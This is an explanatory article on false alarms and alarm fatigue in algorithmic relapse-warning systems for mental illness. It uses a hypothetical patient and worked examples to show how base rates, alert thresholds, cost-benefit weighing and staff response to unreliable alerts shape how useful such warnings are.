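# False alarms and alarm fatigue in AI early warning systems for mental health relapse

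## What a relapse alert is and when it counts as a false alarm

A relapse alert is a monitoring system's warning that a person with a history of mental illness may soon fall ill again. The system may use questionnaires, phone and wearable data, or health records. Researchers have tried such systems for depression, bipolar disorder and psychosis. In bipolar disorder, depression alternates with mania (high energy, little sleep, and an elated or irritable mood) or its milder form, hypomania. Psychosis, which is common in schizophrenia, is a loss of touch with reality.

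Of people who have had an episode of major depression, 50% to 80% will relapse at least once in their lives, according to *Administrative criteria in the relapse of depressive disorder* (2026). About half of people relapse within three years of a first episode of psychosis, according to the interview study *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse* (2025). Clinicians mostly learn of a change in mood at an appointment or in a phone call, as Kutcher, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) note in *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*. The person may not notice the change either. Ludwig, Bittendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals of bipolar relapse*, cite research in which 28% to 50% of people with bipolar disorder failed to recognise their own warning signs. Alerts could help patients and clinicians notice a relapse earlier, but most of those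 alerts could be false, and people who receive many false alarms may stop acting on alerts altogether.

### From a week of short nights to a phone call

Nora, an invented patient, is 34, has bipolar disorder and has been well for eight months. Over one week, her phone records about five hours of sleep a night instead of her usual seven and a half, and 50% more steps than normal.

Collecting data like this without asking her anything is passive sensing. Her phone also prompts her every evening to rate her mood, which is active monitoring. The same information, such as sleep, can be collected either way. Ludwig and colleagues logged movement, calls and screen use from phone sensors but took sleep from a daily diary. *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder* (Halabi, Alda and colleagues, 2026) measured sleep with a ring.

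Nora's short nights and long walks are early warning signs, changes that may precede a relapse. Across the 57 studies that Kutcher and colleagues reviewed, mania and hypomania were associated with shorter sleep and higher, more variable activity. An older review, *Initial and relapse prodromes in adult patients with episodes of bipolar disorder* (2020), describes one study in which a drop in sleep preceded a shift towards mania the next day. But in *Can Sleep Parameters Predict Upcoming Mood Episodes in Bipolar Disorder?* (2025), sleep duration did not significantly distinguish the period before mania from stable periods. The changes in Nora's sleep and activity may mean that she is becoming manic, or they may have another cause, such as a deadline.

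Software has to turn the week into a number. In *Predicting Early Warning Signs of Psychotic Relapse From Passive Sensing Data*, Adler, Ben-Zeev and colleagues (2020) show one way to do this, using phone data from 60 people with schizophrenia and related disorders. They trained a neural network to reproduce the hourly data from days when people were relatively well, then measured how much its reproductions of other days differed from the real data. Large, unusual errors gave a high anomaly score, which they averaged over the day and compared with a threshold set separately for each person. A network trained on Nora's good months would reproduce this Tuesday much less accurately than an ordinary one. Suppose her score is usually about 2 and is now 6. The system would send an alert if her threshold were 5, but not if it were 7.

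The alert may go to Nora, to her clinical team, or to both. In her case, a nurse phones, asks about the nights, and brings her next appointment forward. Most research stops well before anyone acts on an alert. Adler and colleagues computed their flags afterwards from stored data, so each flag represents an alert that a live system might have sent.

### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

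An alert is correct if a relapse follows and a false alarm if none does. Without an alert, a relapse is a miss, and the absence of a relapse is a correct silence. In a small study of schizophrenia, *Anomaly detection to predict relapse risk in schizophrenia*, Henson, D'Mello and colleagues (2021) followed 63 patients and 27 healthy volunteers by phone. Their warning sign was a day with two kinds of unusual reading, for example in movement and in sleep. Thirty-nine people had at least one such day. The paper reports the numbers of misses and correct silences, and the numbers of correct alerts and false alarms can be estimated from its percentages.

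| | Relapse | No relapse |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | True alert: about 24 people | False alarm: about 15 people |
| **No alert** | Miss: 3 people | Correct silence: 48 people |

Sensitivity is the share of real relapses that the system warns of, here 24 of 27, or 89%. Specificity is the share of relapse-free cases in which it stays silent: 48 of 63, about 76%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that turn out to be right, 24 of 39, or 62%. (Henson and colleagues print 75% and 60% for the last two, so the reconstructed counts are out by roughly one person.)

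The base rate is how often the event happens in the group and period being monitored. PPV depends heavily on the base rate, which here was 27 in 90, far higher than in any ordinary week of care. PPV also depends on who is in the group. Eleven of the roughly 15 false alarms came from the healthy volunteers, many of them students with irregular schedules. Excluding the volunteers, about 24 of 28 alerts were correct. If the group had included a few hundred more volunteers, most alerts would have been wrong, even with the same software and threshold.

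Papers often lead with another figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC summarizes performance over every possible threshold, it is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to the number of false alarms at the one threshold a clinic uses. Ludwig and colleagues decided in advance that a model should warn of at least half of coming episodes with a specificity of at least 95%. None of their models met this target, although their AUROCs were between 0.85 and 0.88. A statistical adjustment for each person, which a truly predictive model could not use, helped raise those values.

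### What changes the count

Suppose Nora's score stays above the threshold for six days and she does not relapse. Counting by day gives six false alarms, and counting by week gives one. Counting by person also gives one, even if the same thing happens to Nora again in the autumn.

Published figures differ enormously, partly because studies score different units. Henson and colleagues scored each participant once. Cohen, Naslund and colleagues (2023), in *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia with smartphone digital phenotyping during COVID-19*, used a related method but scored about 62,000 daily data points. They found 188 anomalies, of which 13 fell within 30 days of a relapse. Sensitivity was 0.6% and specificity was 99.7%. Every data point near a relapse without an anomaly counted as a miss, so a single well-timed alert followed by four weeks without another would score as a near-total failure.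 Cohen and colleagues also required readings to be much rarer before counting them as anomalies, and they studied different people, during a pandemic. The difference between 89% and 0.6% therefore doesn't show that the first system is 150 times better.

High specificity, by contrast, can make false alarms seem rarer than they are. Ludwig and colleagues estimate that a specificity of 95%, counted by the day, meant roughly one false alarm per patient per month in their sample. A nurse with 60 such patients would get about two a day.

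Whether an alert counts as a false alarm also depends on the prediction window, the period after the alert in which a relapse must occur for the alert to be correct. Adler and colleagues used 30 days, so an alert 31 days before a relapse counted as false. A longer window turns some false alarms into true alerts. It also raises the base rate, because more days fall within the window before a relapse (726 of 20,137 days, or 3.6%, in their data). But when each day is scored separately, a longer window can lower sensitivity, because there are more days to flag. Adler and colleagues suspect that this lowered their own sensitivity, and they raise the possibility of a window closer to 14 days. A longer window also makes an alert more likely to be correct by chance. For someone who relapses three times a year, 30-day windows cover about a quarter of the year, so about a quarter of randomly timed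 alerts would be correct.

The definition of relapse matters at least as much. In the general sense it is the return or marked worsening of an illness after improvement. Specialists in depression sometimes reserve the word for the return of an episode that treatment had only suppressed, and call a new episode after full recovery a recurrence, a distinction that *Empirical evidence for definitions of episode, remission, recovery, relapse and recurrence* sets out. Prediction studies need something they can record:

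- Ludwig and colleagues interviewed patients every two weeks against diagnostic criteria.
- Henson and colleagues accepted any of four events: a psychiatric admission, a 25% rise on a symptom scale, a clinician's rating of "much worse" or "very much worse", or a flare-up that needed more care.
- Health systems often go by readmissions, use of services or changes in medication, according to *Administrative criteria in the relapse of depressive disorder*.

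No one in Henson and colleagues' study was admitted to hospital, so if admission had been the only criterion for relapse, every alert would have been a false alarm.

Halabi and colleagues compared two cut-offs for mania symptoms in 178 people with bipolar disorder, who filled in a weekly questionnaire scored from 0 to 20. They counted 133 symptomatic intervals in 43 people with a cut-off of 10, and 392 in 93 people with a cut-off of 6, which is the usual one for screening. An alert in a week with a score of 8 is therefore correct if the cut-off is 6 but a false alarm if it is 10. Models based on sleep data separated symptomatic from stable periods about equally well under both cut-offs (AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.89), but the two sets of risk estimates were almost uncorrelated (0.016). These models detected current symptoms and did not forecast later ones, but a forecasting model would require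 the same choice of cut-off.

### Useful alerts that count as false

Some alerts go down as false alarms although a clinician would have been glad of them.

A person may get worse without meeting the definition of relapse. Ludwig and colleagues coded symptoms below the diagnostic threshold as euthymia, meaning stable mood. If Nora spends ten days sleeping badly, overspending and quarrelling with her sister, and then recovers just short of a hypomanic episode, the alert that caught the change counts as a false alarm.

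Relapse may also come just after the window ends. This may have happened in the data of Adler and colleagues, where the average anomaly rate had already risen before the 30-day period began. Any early anomalies that reflected the coming relapse still counted as false. Other relapses are never recorded. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have relapsed between monthly interviews without reporting it.

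An alert is hardest to classify when the response to it prevents a relapse. The nurse phones Nora, the psychiatrist adjusts her medication, she sleeps, and no relapse follows. If relapse means hospital admission, the alert counts as false because the response succeeded. *Prodrome or risk syndrome*, a discussion of terms in bipolar disorder, notes that clinicians can fully identify a prodrome, the early symptoms that lead into an episode, only after the episode has begun, and that treatment may interrupt the process before then. A looser definition creates the opposite problem. If a step up in care counts as relapse, as it could under Henson and colleagues' fourth criterion, the psychiatrist's response to the alert can itself make the alert count as correct.

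This argument needs a limit, because it could excuse any system. After a month without a relapse, Nora's record looks the same whether treatment prevented one or none was coming. Only comparing a group that has alerts with one that doesn't can separate the two explanations. Ortiz and Mulsant (2024), in *Beyond Step Count*, judged that recent trials had not shown better outcomes from adding this kind of monitoring to care. Some false alarms are surely prevented relapses, but there is no good reason to assume that many are.

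### Three things that "alarm fatigue" can mean

False alarms waste time and cause worry. They may also lead to alarm fatigue, a slower or weaker response to warnings after exposure to many of them, especially false or unhelpful ones. The term comes from hospitals, where staff also speak of nonactionable alarms, which need no clinical response even when the measurement behind them is correct. Alert burden is the number of alerts a person must deal with in a given time.

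Researchers do not agree on what alarm fatigue is, and they use the term for at least three different things. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications, many of which gave no formal definition, and counted 27 methods of measuring it.

Alerts can go unanswered for three reasons. The first is sensory habituation, in which people stop noticing a sound or pop-up that keeps recurring. The second is reasoned discounting, which Michels and colleagues describe as the "crying wolf" effect. People learn that a source is often wrong and give it less weight, which may be sensible. The third is lack of time. A nurse can notice an alert and believe it, but not have a free half-hour to ring the patient.

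Habituation, discounting and overload have different remedies. A new sound or layout may help with habituation, but it won't help a nurse who has learned that nine in ten alerts come to nothing, or one who has no time to respond. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to distinguish these mechanisms using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and acceptance was also lower where more of the reminders were repeats. Habituation would predict a steady decline in acceptance over time, but six newly introduced reminders showed no such decline. Six reminders is a small sample. The study also cannot separate overload from discounting, because a repeated reminder both takes time and teaches people to expect nothing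 new. In hospital interviews published in 2026 as *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant attributed their lack of fatigue to the alerts being too poor to rely on.

A good system sends a given patient at most a few relapse alerts a month, and they don't sound at a bedside, so habituation is probably the smallest of the three worries. Discounting can affect Nora as well as her nurse, and lack of time depends on how many patients the nurse has.

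Lowering the alert threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The usual way to choose a threshold is to weigh the harm of a missed relapse against the harm of a false alarm. This assumes that people respond to the hundredth alert as they did to the first. If they don't, a lower threshold could detect more relapses in the data but lead to help in fewer of them. How should relapse alerts trade sensitivity against specificity when most alerts will be false and the people who receive them may stop responding?

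## How relapse rates and costs determine where to set the alert threshold

Even an accurate system sends mostly false alarms when relapse is rare. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the exact share of alarms that are false.

### From sensitivity and specificity to PPV

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 four-week windows, each covering one patient, a base rate of 4% means that 40 windows contain a relapse and 960 do not. Suppose alert system A has a low threshold, which gives it a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 65%, and system B has a high threshold, which gives it a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 95%.

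| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| **True alerts** | 70% of 40 = 28 | 40% of 40 = 16 |
| **Missed relapses** | 12 | 24 |
| **False alarms** | 35% of 960 = 336 | 5% of 960 = 48 |
| **PPV** | 28 of 364 = 7.7% | 16 of 64 = 25% |

The same calculation as a formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Odds make this calculation easier to do mentally. Before any alert, the odds of relapse are 40 to 960, or 1 to 24. An alert multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate (1 − specificity). For System A, this ratio is 70 ÷ 35, or 2, so the odds after an alert are 2 to 24, or 1 to 12. For System B, the ratio is 40 ÷ 5, or 8, so the odds after an alert are 8 to 24, or 1 to 3.

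A nurse with 30 patients covers 390 such windows a year, with 15 or 16 relapses among them. System A would send her about 142 alerts, 11 of them correct. System B would send about 25, of which 6 are correct.

System B's figures are realistic for a rare event. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) describes a model for intensive care, where 2.8% of cases deteriorated. At the chosen threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 26.6%, a specificity of 97.7% and a PPV of 25.1%, which means about three false alarms for each true alert.

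A base rate of 4% per four weeks is about right for many people with bipolar disorder, if relapse means any new mood episode. *Characteristics of rapid cycling in 1261 bipolar disorder patients* (Miola, Tondo and colleagues, 2023) followed 870 people for at least a year at clinics in Cagliari and Rome. Patients with no history of rapid cycling (four or more episodes within 12 months) had a median of 0.51 episodes a year, which is 3.9% per four weeks. Patients with that history had a median of 1.69, or 13% per four weeks.

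A stricter definition of relapse gives a much lower rate. Hett, Morales-Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *Rates and associations of relapse over 5 years*, counted only hospital admissions and referrals to crisis services. They found 1,248 relapses among 2,649 British patients in five years, or about 0.7% per patient every four weeks. For depression, *Depression care trajectories and associations with subsequent depressive episode* reports that 28% of patients in Norwegian general practice had a recurrence within a year. If the risk were constant, that would be 2.5% every four weeks, but most recurrences come early.

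| Group and event | Base rate per four weeks | PPV of System A | PPV of System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder with past rapid cycling, any episode | 13% | 23% | 54% |
| Bipolar disorder without rapid cycling, any episode | 4% | 7.7% | 25% |
| Depression in general practice, recurrence | 2.5% | 4.9% | 17% |
| Bipolar disorder, admission or crisis referral | 0.7% | 1.4% | 5% |

The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every row. They may not be, since a relapse severe enough to need hospital care could well be easier to detect than a mild one. But even if System B detected every relapse, its PPV would be only 12% at a base rate of 0.7%.

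Psychologists had the same problem with their tests 70 years ago. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. Psychologists could seldom check this because, as Meehl and Rosen complained, studies "virtually never" reported base rates. Both imaginary systems fail this standard. Someone who assumed that no patient would relapse would be right in 960 of the 1,000 windows, against 928 for System B and 652 for System A. However, counting correct decisions treats a missed relapse and a needless phone call as equally bad, when a missed relapse is worse, so nobody would run a clinic on that assumption.

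### Frequent checks multiply false alarms

Systems that use phone data often produce a score every day, so every day carries a risk of a false alarm. With a daily specificity of 95%, a patient who stays well all year would set off about 18 false alarms (5% of 365), compared with about 4 at 99%.

A daily specificity of 95% is therefore far worse than System B's 95% over four weeks. If errors were independent from day to day, 76% of well patients would have at least one false alarm in any four weeks. Matching System B would require a daily specificity of about 99.8%.

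Errors on nearby days tend to be correlated. A deadline that keeps Nora up on Monday will probably keep her up on Tuesday, so her false alarms would come in runs, with longer quiet spells between them. The yearly total stays the same, but a nurse can deal with six alarms in a row in one call.

Software can also group alerts. *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (2021) recommends "snoozing", in which the system suppresses further alerts for a time after the first. With a daily specificity of 95%, independent errors and a 28-day snooze, false alerts per well patient would fall from about 18 a year to about 8. But Nora might recover from her deadline and then become manic on day 20 of the snooze, with no new alert. Snoozing is safe only if someone stays in touch with her after the first alert.

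### The cost-based threshold

Suppose that a system puts the probability that Nora will relapse in the next four weeks at *p*. Let B be the benefit of a true alert, compared with silence before the same relapse. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, compared with silence while she is well. An alert brings the benefit B with probability *p* and the cost C with probability 1 − *p*. It is worth sending if:

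*p* × B > (1 − *p*) × C

Rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > C ÷ (C + B)

If the benefit is 20 times the cost, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. The service would then accept up to 20 false alarms for one true alert. Nora would get an alert at an estimated risk of 6% but not at 4%.

The rule requires a real probability of relapse. Nora's anomaly score of 6 is not one, and neither are the outputs of many machine-learning models, even when they lie between 0 and 1. Before using the rule, a service would have to find out how often relapse followed scores like hers. If a model overestimates risk, people whose true risk is below the threshold will receive alerts that aren't worth sending.

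The rule also applies to each alert separately, and a system's average PPV can be high enough even when many of its alerts aren't worth their cost. Suppose that Systems A and B are the same software with different alert thresholds. Moving from System B's threshold to System A's adds 300 alerts, of which only 12 (4%) are correct. This is below the 4.8% minimum, so on average the extra alerts aren't worth their cost. They are also not much better than chance, since 300 random calls among the windows without a System B alert would find about 8 relapses. System A's overall PPV of 7.7% is above the minimum only because it includes System B's better alerts.

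Developers often choose a threshold by a statistical rule instead, commonly by maximizing the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Systems A and B tie on this measure at 0.35, though one sends nearly six times as many alerts as the other. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reject the practice. Maximizing the index implies that the right threshold is the base rate. At a base rate of 4%, that treats a true alert as worth 24 false alarms, whether or not anyone believes it is. They similarly object to fixed targets such as "at least 90% sensitivity", because the same target can require very different thresholds in different groups. There is also no AUROC above which a model becomes useful. The intensive care model's threshold came from another statistical rule, the F1 score, which combines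 PPV and sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues rate it the worst of the 32 measures they reviewed.

### What belongs in the cost and the benefit

The burden of a false alarm depends mostly on how people respond to it. If a nurse phones Nora, a false alarm means perhaps half an hour of staff time and an anxious evening for Nora. At a ratio of 20 to 1, the service would spend up to ten hours on needless calls to catch one relapse. Many services would accept that to avert a hospital stay of several weeks.

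If the response to an alert is a higher dose of an antipsychotic, a false alarm needlessly exposes a well person to sedation and weight gain, and a ratio of 20 to 1 looks much less reasonable. Coercion does even more harm. In the interview study *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, participants feared that false alarms would bring blame, unnecessary treatment or restrictions. Some also feared that a wrong prediction could frighten a person into a real relapse. An alert that caused a relapse this way would be recorded as correct.

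*Preparing for the bedside*, which covers a model of postpartum depression risk, keeps the threshold below 50% on the assumption that follow-up does minimal harm at a tolerable cost. That assumption may be reasonable when follow-up means a conversation, but it would need evidence if follow-up meant medication.

A correct alert can lead to a shorter or milder episode, prevent an admission, and limit the harm to the person's work, finances and relationships, but treatment may fail. *Threshold analysis* (2017) extends the standard threshold to allow for this. In the simplest version, the benefit of a true alert is the value of preventing the relapse multiplied by the chance that the response prevents it. Suppose preventing a relapse is worth 20 false alarms. If the response works half the time, the benefit falls to 10 and the threshold rises to 9.1%. If it works one time in four, the threshold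 is 16.7%. If a service has no effective response to offer, the benefit is zero and it should send no alerts, however accurate they are.

Because cost depends on the response, one patient can have several thresholds. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two for a physician who can either treat at once or test first. The physician should do neither below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. Most relapse alerts belong in the middle range, where the nurse's call is the test.

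Suppose a call detects 80% of coming relapses and wrongly raises concern about 10% of well patients, and that its errors are unrelated to the software's. A worrying call makes the odds of relapse eight times higher. If it follows an alert from System A, the probability of relapse rises from 7.7% to 40%, and if it follows one from System B, the probability rises from 25% to 73%. A psychiatrist might reasonably change Nora's medication at 40% but almost certainly should not at 7.7%. A low threshold is therefore much easier to defend when an alert leads to a phone call than when it leads directly to a prescription.

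The person harmed by a false alarm is also not always the one who benefits from the alerts. Nora has the anxious evening, while the health service saves the price of an admission. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the weights can differ between patients, clinicians and health systems. In their example, a model that guides surgery for ovarian tumours, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. A single threshold would also ignore differences in what patients want. If Nora lost a job during her last mania, she might accept 30 false alarms for one useful alert, a threshold of 3.2%. Another patient, whose last crisis ended in detention, might accept only five, a threshold of 16.7%.

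### Net benefit

Once a service has settled on a ratio of benefit to cost, it can compare whole systems. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) proposes a way to do this, based on the idea that the probability at which a person would choose treatment shows how they weigh a missed case against unnecessary treatment. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy for prostate cancer if his risk were at least 20%. The odds at that threshold are 1 to 4, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

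Net benefit uses those odds to subtract false positives from true ones:

Net benefit = true positives ÷ *n* − (false positives ÷ *n*) × (threshold ÷ (1 − threshold))

Here *n* is the number of cases, which are windows in the example. At a threshold of 4.8%, the odds are 1 to 20, so each false alarm subtracts a twentieth of a true alert. Per 1,000 windows, System A scores 28 − 336 ÷ 20 = 11.2, and System B scores 16 − 48 ÷ 20 = 13.6. System B is therefore worth as much as a system that gave 13.6 true alerts and no false alarms.

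Vickers and colleagues compare every model with two policies that need no model, treating everyone and treating no one. Contacting every patient in every window would score 40 − 960 ÷ 20 = −8, and contacting no one would score zero. At 20 to 1, both systems are better than either policy, and System B is the better system even if staff act on every alert.

A decision curve repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds. For the two systems it gives these results:

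| Benefit of a true alert relative to the cost of a false alarm | Threshold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 times | Above 25% | No alerts |
| 3 to 24 times | 4% to 25% | System B |
| 24 to 52 times | 1.9% to 4% | System A |
| More than 52 times | Below 1.9% | Contact everyone |

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, explains where these boundaries come from. A system does better than sending no alerts exactly when its PPV is above the threshold, which is why System B stops being worthwhile at 25%. It does better than contacting everyone exactly when the people it does not flag have an event rate below the threshold. Of the 636 windows without an alert from System A, 12 (1.9%) contain a relapse, so System A does better than contacting everyone at thresholds above 1.9%.

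System B is the better choice at a ratio of 20 to 1, but System A is better at 30 to 1, and few people could say with confidence which ratio is closer to their own view. A service should therefore compare the systems at every ratio that its patients and staff consider plausible.

### When response depends on reliability

Net benefit counts every alert as if staff acted on it. Suppose instead that staff have learned how reliable each system is, and act on 25% of System A's alerts and 75% of System B's. They then reach 7 of the 28 relapses that System A warns of and 12 of the 16 that System B warns of, so System B leads to help in more relapses despite its lower sensitivity.

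In general:

Relapses reached = number of relapses × sensitivity × share of true alerts acted on

Lowering the threshold helps only if sensitivity rises by a larger factor than the response rate falls. System A's sensitivity is 1.75 times System B's. If staff respond to 75% of System B's alerts, System A reaches more relapses only when they respond to more than 43% of its alerts (12 ÷ 28). At a 50% response rate, System A would still reach 14 relapses, compared with 12 for System B.

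That comparison leaves out the cost of acting on false alarms. If an ignored alert has no cost and the ratio is again 20 to 1, System A has a net benefit of 2.8 per 1,000 windows and System B 10.2. Staff would have to act on 91% of System A's alerts for it to match System B. An alert that also goes to Nora's phone can worry her even if the nurse ignores it.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out a model of this kind for weather warnings, starting with Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 to chase a wolf, responding costs $60, while losing three sheep worth $200 each costs $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the probability of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his cries might then be false, and the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms. (Roulston and Smith count the cost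 of responding whether or not there is a wolf, so their ratio of cost to loss is the same threshold as C ÷ (C + B).)

In Roulston and Smith's model, people respond to a smaller share of warnings as the warning threshold falls, and the size of the drop depends on how intolerant they are of false alarms. The best threshold is therefore higher than the ratio of cost to loss, sometimes far higher. In one case the ratio was 0.01 and the best threshold was about 0.30. By their formula, people would respond to about 40% of warnings at a threshold of 0.01 and 79% at the best threshold. Raising the threshold cut the expected cost by more than half.

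The gain was that large only because confident forecasts were common. When they were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold reduced the expected cost by less than 5%, because people responded only to near-certain warnings and there were hardly any to send. Relapse prediction may well be closer to this case, since even System B's alerts are wrong three times in four. Raising the threshold can protect trust, but it doesn't make the forecasts more confident.

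The weakest part of any such model is the link between the reliability of alerts and people's response to them. Roulston and Smith chose a simple curve for this link but say the real relationship is poorly understood. They add that response may depend on recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold would change over time. Only experiments and field data can show whether response falls as alerts become less reliable, and how steeply.

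Lack of time can produce the same reversal even if the nurse believes every alert. Suppose she can follow up only 50 alerts a year. If she takes System A's 142 alerts in the order they arrive, she reaches about 4 relapses. With System B she can follow up all 25 alerts and reaches about 6. System A is better only if she has time for more than about 80 alerts a year. She could also start with System A's highest scores, but then she would be setting a higher threshold by hand.

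Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) analyse limited capacity in more detail in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*. Too few alerts leave staff time unused, while too many let low-risk cases take places from high-risk ones. The threshold that exactly fills the available time isn't always best, because some people ask for help without an alert. When places are short, it may be worth sending a few more alerts than staff can handle, so that more high-risk people compete for places with those who ask unprompted.

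Chan and colleagues tested the idea by simulating a shift in which a physician assistant could check only some of 200 patients for sepsis, using records from eight New York hospitals. Fixed thresholds lost up to 40% of the best threshold's benefit. When capacity was low, a model with an AUROC of 0.806 did up to 22.8% better than one with 0.826, because it was more accurate at the relevant thresholds. A clinical collaborator estimated the response rates, which did not change with the number of false alarms. Including the distrust that false alarms cause would probably favour even higher thresholds.

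### Measures that reveal the burden

A clinic can judge how much work a system will create from these measures, shown here for a nurse with 30 patients:

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per patient-month (four weeks) | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Alerts per clinician-week | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| PPV | 7.7% | 25% |
| Share of alerts acted on (hypothetical) | 25% | 75% |
| Relapses reached per year | 2.7 | 4.7 |

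System A's 2.7 alerts a week would hardly overwhelm a nurse with 30 patients, but the false alarms, 12 out of every 13, might wear her down. With 300 patients, she would get 27 alerts a week and would also run out of time to respond to them. PPV stays the same as the caseload grows, so a clinic needs to know both the PPV and the number of alerts per week.

A clinic can also decide how many false alarms it can tolerate and set the threshold to match. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026), a study of low blood pressure during surgery, takes this approach. According to the paper, the rate of false alarms in new patients may not match the budget. A budget also differs from a net-benefit analysis because it doesn't weigh the harm of a missed event against that of an unnecessary warning. With a budget of 25 alerts a year, the nurse would choose System B even if her patients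 would gladly accept 142.

Lead time, the interval between a true alert and the relapse, also needs reporting. An alert on the first day of a four-week window and one on the evening before an admission both count as correct. The first leaves time for a call, an appointment and a change of medication, while the second may leave time only for the call. A lower threshold may give earlier alerts because a rising score crosses it sooner, an advantage that neither PPV nor net benefit captures. A clinic can measure this advantage by reporting, at each threshold, the median lead time and the share of true alerts that came early enough for staff to act.

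## Experiments on how people respond to unreliable warnings

Roulston and Smith had to assume how fast people stop responding as warnings become less reliable. Psychologists have measured this, mostly with students in simulated control rooms. The students ignored unreliable alarms or responded to them late, but did so much less when they could check an alarm before acting on it.

### Cancelled shocks and ignored alarms

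In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the stress researcher Shlomo Breznitz describes experiments in which he threatened volunteers with a painful electric shock and then cancelled it. Each false alarm made the warnings less credible, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. In one version, volunteers got a three-stage warning and had three minutes to protect themselves before the shock. Most of those who protected themselves acted as soon as the first stage began. Breznitz then added time pressure to try to separate how false alarms affect fear from how they affect protective behaviour. A patient could stop acting on relapse alerts but still be frightened by them.

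A later study by Getty, Swets and colleagues, *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), timed people's responses to warnings with different PPVs. Most responses were quick when at least 39% of warnings were true but slow when only 25% were, which is the PPV of System B.

For a doctoral thesis, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, Bliss (1993) had 138 students work on two computer tasks while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all the alarms or to none. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) published the same percentages in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*.

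Probability matching works badly for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true and a person responds to a random quarter of them, they catch only a quarter of the real events. They also make the right decision 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% if they ignored every alarm.

A nurse who matched probabilities would act on 7.7% of System A's alerts and 25% of System B's. Per 1,000 windows, she would reach about 2 of the 28 relapses that System A warns of and 4 of the 16 that System B warns of. If clinicians behaved like Bliss's students, a service should choose the higher threshold. But those students were guessing whether an alarm was true, while a nurse can phone the patient to check.

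### Checking before acting

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested the effect of checking in four experiments, reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. In the first, 56 students ordered supplies for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. The system flagged 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the sound ones. Manzey and colleagues kept those rates fixed and varied how common faults were, so that the PPV ranged from 10% to 90%.

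The students could not check the alarms. By the second round, they responded to about 16% of alarms when the PPV was 10%, and to almost all of them when it was 70% or 90%. Individual students varied widely. Of the 35 whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and 3 responded to practically all of them. A smooth curve like Roulston and Smith's might therefore be a poor description of how any individual nurse responds, even if it fits a large group of nurses well.

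Ignoring the alarms was also the best policy in this experiment whenever the PPV was below 50%, because students gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one. In a clinic, if a missed relapse counts as much as 20 needless calls, ignoring alarms whenever the PPV is below 50% would be a serious mistake. People do adjust to the stakes, but Bliss's students changed their response rates only modestly when alarms were more critical.

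In the second experiment, 80 other students could open a display that showed for certain whether an alarm was right. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not order supplies. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked nearly all of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. But checking left them less time to order supplies. Across the conditions with a PPV of 50% or less, they placed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

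Manzey and colleagues then lengthened each check to about 14 seconds, and the pattern barely changed. Giving students a third task had a larger effect. Those whose alarms had a PPV of 10% ignored most of them, and 3 of these 12 students ignored more than 90%. At a PPV of 30%, checking was still the most common response.

A phone call to Nora is a check of this kind, so a nurse with time to spare might keep following up alerts that are wrong three times in four, or even nine times in ten, though an overworked nurse probably would not. But a call takes half an hour rather than eight seconds, and it doesn't settle whether Nora is about to relapse. The experiments therefore support a low threshold only where checking is quick and informative and staff have time for it.

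### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

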